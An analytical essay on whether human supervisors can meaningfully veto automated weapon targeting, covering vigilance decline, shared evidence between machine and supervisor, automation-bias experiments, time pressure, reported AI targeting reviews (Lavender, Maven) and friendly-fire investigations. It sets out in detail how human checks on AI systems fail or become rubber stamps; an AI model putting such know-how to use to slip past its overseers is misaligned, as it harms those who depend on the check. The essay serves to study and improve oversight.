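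See's review includes two other studies of professionals. In one, 42 closed-circuit television operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants, looking for behaviour such as picking up a small object. About 23% lost concentration at some point in the first half hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. In the other study, 30 ships' officers stood four-hour watches in a bridge simulator for eight days. On a separate vigilance test, they reacted more slowly and lapsed more often at the end of a watch than at the start.

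Drone supervisors can have even less to do. In 2013, Mary Cummings and colleagues reported a four-hour simulation in which volunteers supervised several unmanned vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time. The second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of it, but returned to the task often enough to help the automation when needed. That may work when a task can wait a minute, but a supervisor may not have that long to catch a misidentified jet.

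The US Army's air defence branch was looking for remedies for declining vigilance by 1963. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, reported 14 experiments. The results favoured a motivational explanation, and rest, supervision and additional monitors helped. Evidence from working crews is still scarce. *The dangers of occupational vigilance*, a review posted by its authors' university in January 2026, found that vigilance declined within 5 to 15 minutes across many kinds of work, but most of its evidence came from simulations. *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026) gives researchers practical guidance on studying vigilance in the field.

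The NORAD method could provide the missing measurement. Researchers would plant friendly tracks, mislabeled as hostile, in the picture a deployed crew was watching, and a lock would stop the weapon from firing at those tracks. They would also plant correctly labeled hostile tracks to measure false vetoes. Some of the errors should be obvious, because a supervisor who lets an obvious one through has probably lapsed. Varying how obvious the rest were would let researchers fit psychometric curves for the start and end of the watch.

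A test would need about 250 planted errors early in the watch and another 250 late in it to detect a fall in the hit rate from 84% to 74%. At one error per watch, that is 500 watches, which the 60 Patriot fire units that served in the Iraq war could have supplied in about nine watches each. A good weapon would probably make fewer errors than that, so crews who knew about the test might become unusually suspicious. Crews under fire would be the best group to study, but a planted track might distract them from a real missile.

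## Whether the supervisor knows anything the machine does not

If the battery's software classifies a friendly jet as a missile partly because the jet's transponder does not reply, even an alert supervisor who sees the same missing reply has the same reason to make that mistake. A second detector adds protection only to the extent that its evidence is independent, meaning that it is misleading on different occasions from the first detector's evidence.

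### Two observers of one target

Suppose the machine and the supervisor both answer the same question: is this track hostile? Their sensitivities are d₁ and d₂. The correlation ρ (rho) between the random errors in their evidence is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. An ideal decision maker who could see both pieces of evidence would give each a weight and add them up. The best weights are proportional to d₁ − ρd₂ for the machine and d₂ − ρd₁ for the supervisor, and the combined sensitivity is then

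d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

Two observers who each have a d′ of 2 reach a combined d′ of 2.83 when ρ is 0, but only 2.11 when ρ is 0.8, barely more than either has alone. Adding more observers hardly helps, because if every pair had a correlation of 0.8, the combined d′ could not exceed 2.24 however many there were.

In this example, ρ is the share of the random variation that both observers have in common. It would be 0.8 if four-fifths of the variation came from the radar returns, the flight path and the missing reply, and one-fifth from how each observer interprets them. The 0.8 is illustrative, but ρ is probably closer to 0.8 than to 0 when the supervisor reads the machine's own display, because any fault that arises before the data reach the screen affects both observers. Failed identification equipment, as on the cruiser USS Gettysburg, can mislead both a crew and its software.

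The supervisor's weight is zero when d₂ equals ρd₁. This happens when the supervisor sees only the machine's evidence, degraded by haste or a poor display. For example, if d′ is 3 for the machine and 2 for the supervisor, and the correlation is two-thirds, the combined d′ is 3, the same as the machine's alone. The supervisor adds no information in this case, even though they could classify 84% of tracks correctly on their own.

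### Why overall accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose half the tracks are hostile, and the machine and the supervisor each have a d′ of 2. Either one alone would classify 84% of tracks correctly. The machine proposes an attack on every track it labels hostile, and the supervisor vetoes the attack if the track looks friendly.

| | Independent evidence (ρ = 0) | Mostly shared evidence (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
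| Best possible combined d′ | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| Wrong engagements stopped | 84% | 38% |
| Right engagements stopped | 16% | 7% |
| Supervisor's d′ for "the machine is wrong" | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The supervisor is equally accurate in both columns when judged on all tracks. But the tracks the machine gets wrong include a high proportion of friendly aircraft that look hostile on radar. When the supervisor and the machine share most of their evidence, those aircraft look hostile to the supervisor too. A supervisor who scored 84% in a simulator full of ordinary tracks might therefore catch fewer than half of the machine's misidentifications. The 84% and 16% rates in earlier examples assume the better case, in which less of the evidence is shared.

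A supervisor's independence from the machine can come from having different data or from interpreting the same data differently. A second radar, airbase staff who know which jets are returning, or a pilot who can see the aircraft could give a radar battery's crew different data. A drone operator may see the same video as the classifier, but people and image-recognition software tend to fail on different pictures, as suggested by the school bus that software mistook for an ostrich. The supervisor of a radar battery often has neither separate data nor a different way of interpreting the machine's data.

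Disagreement between observers is a sign that their evidence differs. The U.S. Army's *Disagreements help team perception, study finds* describes a study in which disagreement helped teams identify armoured vehicles without technical aids.

### When people give up a right answer

Independent evidence is useless if the supervisor abandons it as soon as the machine disagrees. Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Approving a wrong engagement is an error of commission, while failing to override one looks more like an error of omission, which experiments have studied less.

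In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to worthless advice. In the first of two experiments, 135 participants acted as drone operators. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

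People's first identifications were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%. In 62% of cases, their decision about the missile contradicted their first identification. These percentages imply that people changed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they didn't follow the robot blindly. Those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it.

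Whether this was overtrust depends on the standard. The robot described itself as fallible, but nobody told participants that its advice was random, and they never learned whether they had been right. Participants who only half remembered a picture and thought the robot was good at processing images had a sensible reason to switch. They were wrong about the robot's ability, but they had no way to check it. A supervisor in a war may also be unable to check a classifier.

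In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Participants were also more likely to change their answer when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested.

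### Cadets, pilots and soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country sample, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of the trials where it was wrong, compared with 18% for the civilians.

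That is encouraging for the veto, but the 8% counts only switches. The cadets' miss rate also includes first answers that were already wrong and so matched the AI's wrong advice from the start. In untimed practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, hardly better than guessing. If the cadets did equally well in the main task, about 23% of their first answers would have matched the AI's error and another 8% would have changed to match it. Roughly 31% of their final answers would then have been wrong. Eliminating automation bias would not have prevented about three-quarters of those errors, because they would have involved no deference to the AI.

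The study can't show that military training caused the difference, because the cadets took the test three years after the civilians and were better at the task. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested (8.5% of trials compared with 4.6%), whether it was a person or a machine. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if testing had made the advice better, but in the experiment it hadn't. A weapon's certificate could likewise make a supervisor more likely to defer to the weapon on a battlefield its testers never considered.

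Smaller studies of military personnel suggest that stated trust in a machine is a poor guide to how people will use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty aviators in a simulator with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used the automation. They followed its prompts more when their mental workload was higher, which is when a supervisor would have the least attention for a separate check. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants with a robot adviser often questioned its moral understanding, and none described following it blindly. But participants reported this themselves, and the task involved moral choices, not identification.

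*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, an older live-fire experiment, bears more directly on what soldiers see for themselves. Twelve military police soldiers fired rifles fitted with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable, while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. How well the soldiers could see had a significant effect even with the aid, as one would expect if they were still using their own eyes.

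An organisation can also lead operators to defer to a machine even when they have no bias of their own. Lauren Kahn's chapter in *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025) traces automation bias partly to a system's design and an organisation's procedures. A Patriot crew that trusted the software was doing its job as the army had trained it to do.

### When people ignore good advice

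Many experiments find the opposite problem. In three experiments published in 2002, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had nearly 275 students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. The students tended to rely on themselves and were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how much people lose this way. In three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 participants, people judged whether a pattern of dots contained more orange or more blue. On some trials they first saw the answer from an aid they knew was right 93% of the time. The aid had a d′ of 3, and the experimenters generated its errors separately from anything the participants saw, so its evidence was independent of theirs.

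The participants' hit and false alarm rates give a d′ of about 2.0 without the aid and 2.6 with it. Ideally combining a person's d′ of 2 with the aid's d′ of 3 would give 3.6. Working from each participant's scores, Bartlett and McCarley estimate that aided performance fell 1.00 short of the ideal and 0.29 short of what people would have achieved by leaving every decision to whichever was better, themselves or the aid. Participants did better with the aid than without it, but on average the aid alone would have done better still. A human veto can therefore reduce overall accuracy even when the person has useful independent evidence.

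The loss came from participants adjusting too little to the aid's verdict. An ideal participant would have moved the criterion about 1.2 units towards the aid's answer, but the real participants moved it slightly more than half a unit. This helped them catch errors. The fitted averages imply that they overruled the aid in roughly 70% of the cases where it was wrong, while an ideal user would have done so in fewer than half. But they also overruled it several times as often as the ideal user when it was right, so although they could correct the machine, in this task they overruled it too often to get the best overall result.

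Later studies found similar losses. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, reported that aids with 85% or 96% reliability improved people's discrimination, though in recent experiments aided performance had fallen well short of the best possible. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people used an aid for comparing faces very inefficiently. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

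The West Point study also reports that aversion to the AI's advice was more common than bias towards it, occurring in 44% of trials for cadets and 45% for civilians. Those figures are hard to use because they seem to include every trial in which the AI was right and the participant kept their first answer, even if that answer already agreed with the AI's.

### Misjudging the machine

Following a random robot and neglecting a good aid may be the same failing, since in both cases people adjusted their reliance too little to the quality of the advice. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this with an aid meant for infantry. The soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. Bryant (2009) explains in *Combat Identification (15au)* that the absence of a reply doesn't identify an enemy. The target could be hostile, a civilian, or a friend whose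 transponder has failed, and the right response depends on how often each occurs.

Wang and colleagues had 24 participants shoot at figures in a simulation, with and without the aid, and told half of them how reliable it was. They compared each person's criterion with the best one for that level of reliability. Participants who had to work out the reliability for themselves judged it poorly, and those who were told it relied on the aid more appropriately. Knowing the error rate helps a supervisor set the criterion, but only further evidence about a silent target can show whether it is a friend.

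The type of task probably also matters. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had to classify every picture, had nothing else to do and learned after each trial whether they were right. Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency when people had to check the automation alongside other work. A weapon's supervisor might resemble the first group during a deliberate strike and the second during a long watch. Experiments with clear pictures probably also overstate how well a veto works, because they give people evidence that a radar battery's crew may lack.

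### How much of the outcome the supervisor determines

Israeli researchers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer developed a measure of the human's causal contribution. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. If H stands for entropy, the human's share of responsibility is

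share = H(outcome, given the machine's information) / H(outcome)

If the machine's output is enough to predict every outcome, the share is zero no matter who presses the button, but it is 100% if the output doesn't help predict the outcome.

In the earlier table, the machine labels 50 of 100 tracks hostile and proposes to attack them. A supervisor with independent evidence vetoes about 13 of the attacks and allows 37. Before anyone knows the machine's label, the uncertainty about whether a given track will be attacked is 0.95 bits. For the 50 tracks labelled harmless, the label removes all the uncertainty. For the other 50, 0.84 bits remain until the supervisor decides, so the average over all 100 tracks is 0.42 bits. The supervisor's share of the uncertainty is therefore 0.42/0.95, or 44%.

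With a correlation of 0.8, the supervisor vetoes only about six attacks, and the supervisor's share falls to 27%. A supervisor who approves everything has a share of zero. Douer and Meyer found that the human's share is often low even when the human performs major functions, and they concluded that a policy of keeping people "in the loop" can be misleading.

The measure counts any unpredictability in the supervisor's choices, including mistakes, as a human contribution. A supervisor who decided on each proposed attack by tossing a coin would have a share of 62%, more than either supervisor in the example, but would not reliably protect anyone. A high share is therefore evidence of safety only if d′ is also high. The share also measures causal influence, not blame. Douer and Meyer describe their work in *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) as an initial step, and the model assumes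 that the abilities of the human and the machine are known and stable.

### Separating shared evidence from deference

A supervisor who misses an error may have had no evidence against the machine, or may have had some and deferred anyway. An experiment with trained crews could distinguish these cases. All the crews would supervise the same simulated battery, with the same rate of planted misidentifications. Half would see only the data the software used, and half would also have a separate source, such as a camera. The researchers would adjust the picture quality until both groups were equally accurate on ordinary tracks without the software's help. Within each group, half the crews would see the machine's label first, and half would record their own judgment before seeing it.

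If shared evidence is the main problem, the crews with the camera should catch many more errors, regardless of when they see the label. If deference is the main problem, the crews who commit to a judgment before seeing the label should do better, with or without the camera. The order may matter less than expected, since Bartlett and McCarley cite an earlier study in which people relied on an aid about equally whether they saw its advice before or after the evidence.

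About 14 planted errors in each group would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the table (84% against 38%). At a base rate of 2%, that means 700 proposed engagements per group. Detecting smaller differences would take hundreds of errors, spread over many operators.

Armed forces could estimate the correlation for real crews without planting any errors. During an exercise, supervisors would classify tracks without seeing the software's labels, and analysts would count the friendly aircraft that both got wrong. If the software and the supervisors each misjudged 16% of friendly aircraft, they would both misjudge about 2.5% of them if their evidence were independent, and nearly 10% if its correlation were 0.8.

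## How much checking fits in the time available

A camera feed or a second radar helps only if the supervisor has time to look at it. People who decide faster usually make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes it as nearly universal in choice behaviour, from insects to primates.

### The curve

To measure the trade-off, experimenters control when people answer. In the method that *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* describes, participants look at a target, wait for a tone and then have about 300 milliseconds to respond. The experimenters vary the wait and calculate d′ for each length of time. Researchers usually fit the results with this curve:

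d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−r(t − δ))) for t greater than δ, and zero before that

For a supervisor, t is the time since the proposed engagement appeared on the screen. The delay δ (delta) is the time before the supervisor learns anything useful. The limit λ (lambda) is the d′ that the supervisor would approach with unlimited time. The rate r determines how quickly d′ rises towards that limit, and e is the constant approximately equal to 2.718. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* notes that d′ reaches about 63% of its limit at time δ + 1/r.

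Suppose λ is 3, r is 0.1 per second and δ is 5 seconds. These values are invented for illustration. The supervisor keeps the false veto rate at 5%.

| Time to check | d′ | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0 | 5% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2 | 32% |
| 20 seconds | 2.3 | 75% |
| 60 seconds | 3.0 | 91% |

Extending the check from ten seconds to 20 helps far more than extending it from 20 to 60. The first five seconds don't help at all, because d′ is still zero. With these numbers, the five seconds Viteznik would guarantee would end just as the check began to be useful. A supervisor with ten seconds could still catch 75% of the errors by vetoing more readily, but would then also stop about 31% of the correct engagements.

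The delay also affects how a busy supervisor should divide the time. If a system proposes six attacks a minute, spending ten seconds on each catches 32% of the errors. Spending 20 seconds on each of three and approving the other three unexamined catches 38%, with half as many false vetoes. A rule that requires the supervisor to examine every attack can therefore catch fewer errors than one that lets some go unexamined, though the second rule would be hard to defend to the people under the unexamined attacks.

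More time can't raise the limit, λ. If the supervisor has only the radar returns that misled the software, λ is low and an extra minute adds little. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, tested which part of the curve an automated aid changes. Volunteers looked for a knife in X-rayed bags for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. One aid, right 90% of the time, circled a suspicious area, and another recommended stopping or passing the bag. λ was 2.39 without an aid, 2.62 with the recommendation and 2.98 with the circle, but only the difference between the circle and no aid had substantial statistical support. Neither aid made people process the picture faster. The benefit disappeared when the aids were right only 60% of the time.

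These volunteers took a second or two to find a knife. Checking whether a building is still a barracks could take many minutes, so although the curve may have the same shape for targeting, its time scale will be different.

### What haste does to people with automated aids

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, 45 people looked for guns and knives in X-rayed bags, with and without an aid that was right 85% of the time. Those who had up to ten seconds per bag reached a sensitivity of 2.81, compared with 1.96 for those who had five. The aid did not significantly change sensitivity. Time pressure mainly increased misses, perhaps partly because the experimenters counted late answers as "no target". Similarly, a weapon that fires unless a supervisor overrides it will go ahead if the supervisor doesn't respond in time.

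Haste also changed where people looked. The experimenters put most of the weapons in one quarter of the picture. People given ten seconds found weapons equally well everywhere, but those given five seconds did about five percentage points worse when a weapon was somewhere unexpected. Haste could therefore make a supervisor even more likely to miss an unusual kind of misidentification.

People given a longer deadline don't necessarily use all the extra time. For correct answers, people with a ten-second limit took 4.8 seconds on average, and those with a five-second limit took 3.2.

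Time pressure can also make people rely more on the machine. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether the faces belonged to the same person, saw the answer from a system they knew to be 92.3% accurate, and answered again. They changed their answers in 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. These changes mostly helped because the system was usually right, but participants' final accuracy never exceeded 80%.

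The trials where the system was wrong matter more for a veto. On those trials, seeing the system's verdict cut people's accuracy by 44% after two seconds of viewing and by 31% after ten. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Confidence seems to be part of the explanation, since a shorter look leaves more people guessing. People switched to the system's wrong answer in 33% of the trials where they had been guessing and in 7% of those where they had felt certain.

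Medical experiments provide weak evidence for the same effect. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), people used AI advice to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Their reliance on the advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) found no significant overall effect of time pressure on accuracy. But in the 38 cases where wrong advice led people to change a good estimate, their errors were larger under time pressure.

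Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a drone simulation with an automated aid. Time pressure improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was not. People with plenty of time tend to overrule a good aid too often, and haste can correct that. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* suggests that time pressure helps only when the target is hard to find. Even then, overall accuracy improves because people defer to the machine more, so a supervisor will approve more of its correct engagements but catch fewer of its mistakes.

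### Holding fire in a hurry

Simulated shooting tasks test whether people can hold back when a quick shot is usually right. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, soldiers were supposed to shoot most targets and spare a few. They fired on about 40% of those they should have spared, and the rate was high whether or not the experimenters had tired them first. Researchers attribute such errors to a failure to suppress a repetitive action. *Examining cognition in action* reports that laboratory tests of attentional control predict how soldiers perform in simulated combat drills.

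This is a problem for consent, because if supervisors approve dozens of attacks in quick succession, approving becomes a habit that they must interrupt to veto one. However, the 40% is not a forecast for weapons crews. The soldiers had to aim as well as decide, and without a slower version of the task, nobody can tell how much of the error came from haste and how much from habit.

An existing task could separate the two. *Intra-Individual Variability in Vagal Control Is Associated With Response Inhibition Under Stress* describes a simulator in which pairs of figures appear for two seconds and people must fire only at those holding a pistol. Researchers could repeat the task with one, four and eight seconds, making armed figures common in some sessions and rare in others. This would trace the speed-accuracy curve for friendly fire.

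### Who sets the clock

In air defence, the time limit depends on how soon the incoming weapon will arrive. Suppose a radar detects a missile 60 kilometres away, travelling at 1,500 metres per second. It will arrive in 40 seconds. If the interceptor has to launch 15 seconds before impact, the supervisor has 25 seconds to decide, enough to catch 83% of errors on the invented curve. If the software takes ten of those seconds to label the target, the supervisor has 15 and catches 60%. The crew can't extend the deadline, but a radar placed further forward would give them more time.

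When the system mislabels a friendly jet as a missile, there is no real deadline, because no missile is coming. But the supervisor can't discover the error without more time than the apparent deadline allows. Having more time doesn't ensure that a crew uses it well, since the crew of the USS Vincennes had minutes before it shot down an airliner in 1988.

In a planned strike, the target is often a building that will still be there tomorrow, so the time for each check depends on how many targets the commander wants and how many people review them. The commander can double that time by halving the number of targets or doubling the number of reviewers.

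Some attacks combine long preparation with quick decisions. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Pentagon's Maven software detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Planners had time to prepare the raid, but the commander had much less time to judge an approaching vehicle. The software apparently detected a real vehicle, but whether it was a threat is disputed.

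### Twenty seconds per name

The best-known account of hurried review in planned strikes concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that the magazine +972 described in April 2024. The account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence sources, according to The Conversation, and a Guardian report used the same sources. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims, the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants, and at one point listed up to 37,000 people as potential targets. One source said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, and the sources put the error rate at about 10%, according to Longreads (2024).

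The Israeli military disputes this account. According to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of a CNN report, the military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviews targets carefully before strikes.

If the sources are right, the 75% that the invented curve gives for 20 seconds is far too high. The officers mostly checked that the target was a man, sometimes by listening to a voice. That check can catch an error only when the wrongly marked person is a woman. If women made up a fifth of the errors, its hit rate could not exceed 20%, even with an hour per name. One source quoted by Common Dreams claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The same source said that the officers had checked more thoroughly at first but stopped doing so when they came to rely on the system.

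The list was short enough to check more slowly. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours, which 25 officers working eight-hour days could finish in about a month. An army at war may have better uses for 25 intelligence officers, so the time spent on each name depends on its priorities. At an error rate of 10%, the list would contain about 3,700 people who did not belong on it.

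### Targets per day in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Their central tool, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence sources to identify and rank targets, and also used Anthropic's Claude model. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds and that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot.

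Neither statement reveals how long anyone spent checking a target. A simple sum gives the time that a given standard of checking would require:

minutes of work per reviewer per day = targets per day × minutes per check ÷ reviewers

The military has not said how many reviewers it used, but *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives a rough idea of scale. It reports that in 2022 an Army corps using Maven did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The table treats those 20 as full-time reviewers, which overstates the time they had for checking, because they handled the corps's whole targeting process.

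| Targets per day | Minutes per check | Reviewers | Work per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (first day) | 10 | 20 | 8.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 30 | 60 | 8.3 hours |
| 340 (38-day average) | 30 | 20 | 8.5 hours |

Twenty people could spend ten minutes, but not half an hour, on each of the first day's targets. Sixty people could spend half an hour on each, and sixty is still far fewer than 2,000. The pace of strikes therefore doesn't prove that the checks were hasty. Staff may also have reviewed many of those targets weeks earlier. Planned air missions normally have a 72-hour cycle, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who think AI could shorten it.

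Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators' time to review a target was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow, but he did not say how long they had (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon has not released its findings. If the intelligence was outdated, a longer look at the same file would not have helped. Someone would have needed time to get a recent picture of the building or follow up the warnings.

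### What speed can buy

Speed can also save lives. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force special operations, credits AI with cutting the time to get a threat warning into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. In C4ISRNET's *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, he says the military has data showing that the tool saved many aircraft. The case for speed is much stronger for warnings than for strikes, because a false warning may only send a crew on a detour. But faster strikes can protect civilians too, by destroying a missile launcher before it fires or by leaving less time for someone to walk into a targeted building between the last look and the explosion.

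Defenders of faster targeting can add that slow review may not be possible in a larger war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that David Deptula, a retired general, doubts that a targeting system built for counterinsurgency would be useful against an opponent like China. If he is right, the realistic choice might be between a quick check and none.

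Machines might also free people to concentrate on hard cases. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, by Patton, Wickens and colleagues, reports a simulation in which an imperfect aid that highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile made people faster and more accurate. For a supervisor, the aid would have to highlight the engagements most likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 proposals arrive and the supervisor has an average of ten seconds for each. On the invented curve, spending ten seconds on every proposal catches 32% of errors. If the machine flags the 20 proposals with the lowest confidence scores, the supervisor can spend 50 seconds on each of those and none on the rest. This catches 73% of all errors if the flagged group contains 80% of them, but only 18% if the flags are no better than chance. Flagging beats an even split only if the flagged group contains more than about 35%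 of the errors, so it depends on the machine giving low confidence scores to its mistakes. A school labeled as a barracks with high confidence would go unchecked.

Commanders also have to let reviewers use the saved time for longer checks. They can instead cut staff or strike more targets. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

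### Records that would settle it

To find out where the saved time goes, investigators would need the number of targets reviewed and the number of reviewers on each shift, before and after a military adopts such a tool. If reviewers spend more minutes on each target, especially doubtful ones, the saved time is going to checking, but if they spend fewer while the number of strikes grows, commanders are using it to attack more targets. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, but the number of US strikes that used its algorithms remains classified.

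The log of proposals needed to measure the base rate could also show what the checks achieve, if each entry recorded when the reviewer opened and closed the proposal, what evidence the reviewer looked at, the machine's stated confidence and the decision. Lewis considers checking the results afterwards more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls for documenting decisions by operators, commanders and legal advisers in a form that outsiders can review.

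Even complete logs could make extra time look harmful when it helps, because people spend longer on difficult targets and make more mistakes on them. An exercise could avoid this problem by planting errors among the proposals and randomly giving reviewers time limits of 10, 20 or 60 seconds. About 20 planted errors at each time limit would be enough to distinguish a hit rate of 32% from one of 75%, and about 85 would be enough to distinguish 75% from 91%.

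## What friendly-fire investigations show

Investigators have examined in detail some shootdowns that happened under wartime pressures no exercise can copy. In most of the well-documented cases, a person made the wrong identification. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the only ones in which software clearly labeled a friendly aircraft as a target and a supervisor let the attack go ahead. The other cases are still relevant to the veto because a second person could often have stopped the attack and, like a supervisor, had to notice someone else's mistake in time.

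| Incident | Source of the wrong identification | Who could have stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The crew, reading accurate data | The captain |
| Black Hawk helicopters, 1994 | A fighter pilot, judging by eye | The second pilot and the crew of a radar plane |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | The software | The battery's crew |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | An operator with a misaligned launcher | A command centre he could not reach |
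| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The crew, with faulty identification equipment | The captain and the strike group's staff |
| Three F-15Es, March 2026 | Reportedly a Kuwaiti pilot | Not disclosed |
| F-16, December 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### Accurate data, misread

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft, and flew towards the ship. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and collected accurate data. Aegis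 tracked aircraft, but people had to decide what type they were.

The crew made two serious mistakes with these data. First, an operator sent an IFF query and got back a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, but the airliner wasn't sending that code. The reply may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had aimed the query at the area around the airfield and the aim didn't follow the airliner as it flew away. Second, when the airliner was within about 15 nautical miles, a sailor reported that it was descending, although it was climbing. Three other members of the watch also believed it was descending.

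Their agreement added little evidence if they shared a source of error. Crowe noted that the others may have heard the first report instead of reaching their conclusion independently.

Both mistakes reduced the captain's sensitivity, because the reports that reached him no longer distinguished a climbing airliner from a diving fighter. Crowe doubted that correcting them would have saved the airliner. The crew had labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14, and Crowe thought the captain would have had to treat it as a threat under either label. This argument is about the captain's criterion, which was to hold fire only on strong evidence that the aircraft was harmless. After a missile attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, new rules had stressed that commanders didn't have to wait to be shot at, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around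 the Fourth of July. The captain had less than five minutes to get evidence that the aircraft was harmless, and one officer's suggestion that it might be a commercial flight wasn't enough.

According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, USS Sides, a nearby frigate, correctly identified the same aircraft as non-hostile and turned its attention elsewhere seconds before the Vincennes fired. A crew could therefore reach the right answer from the evidence, at least if it wasn't in a gun battle.

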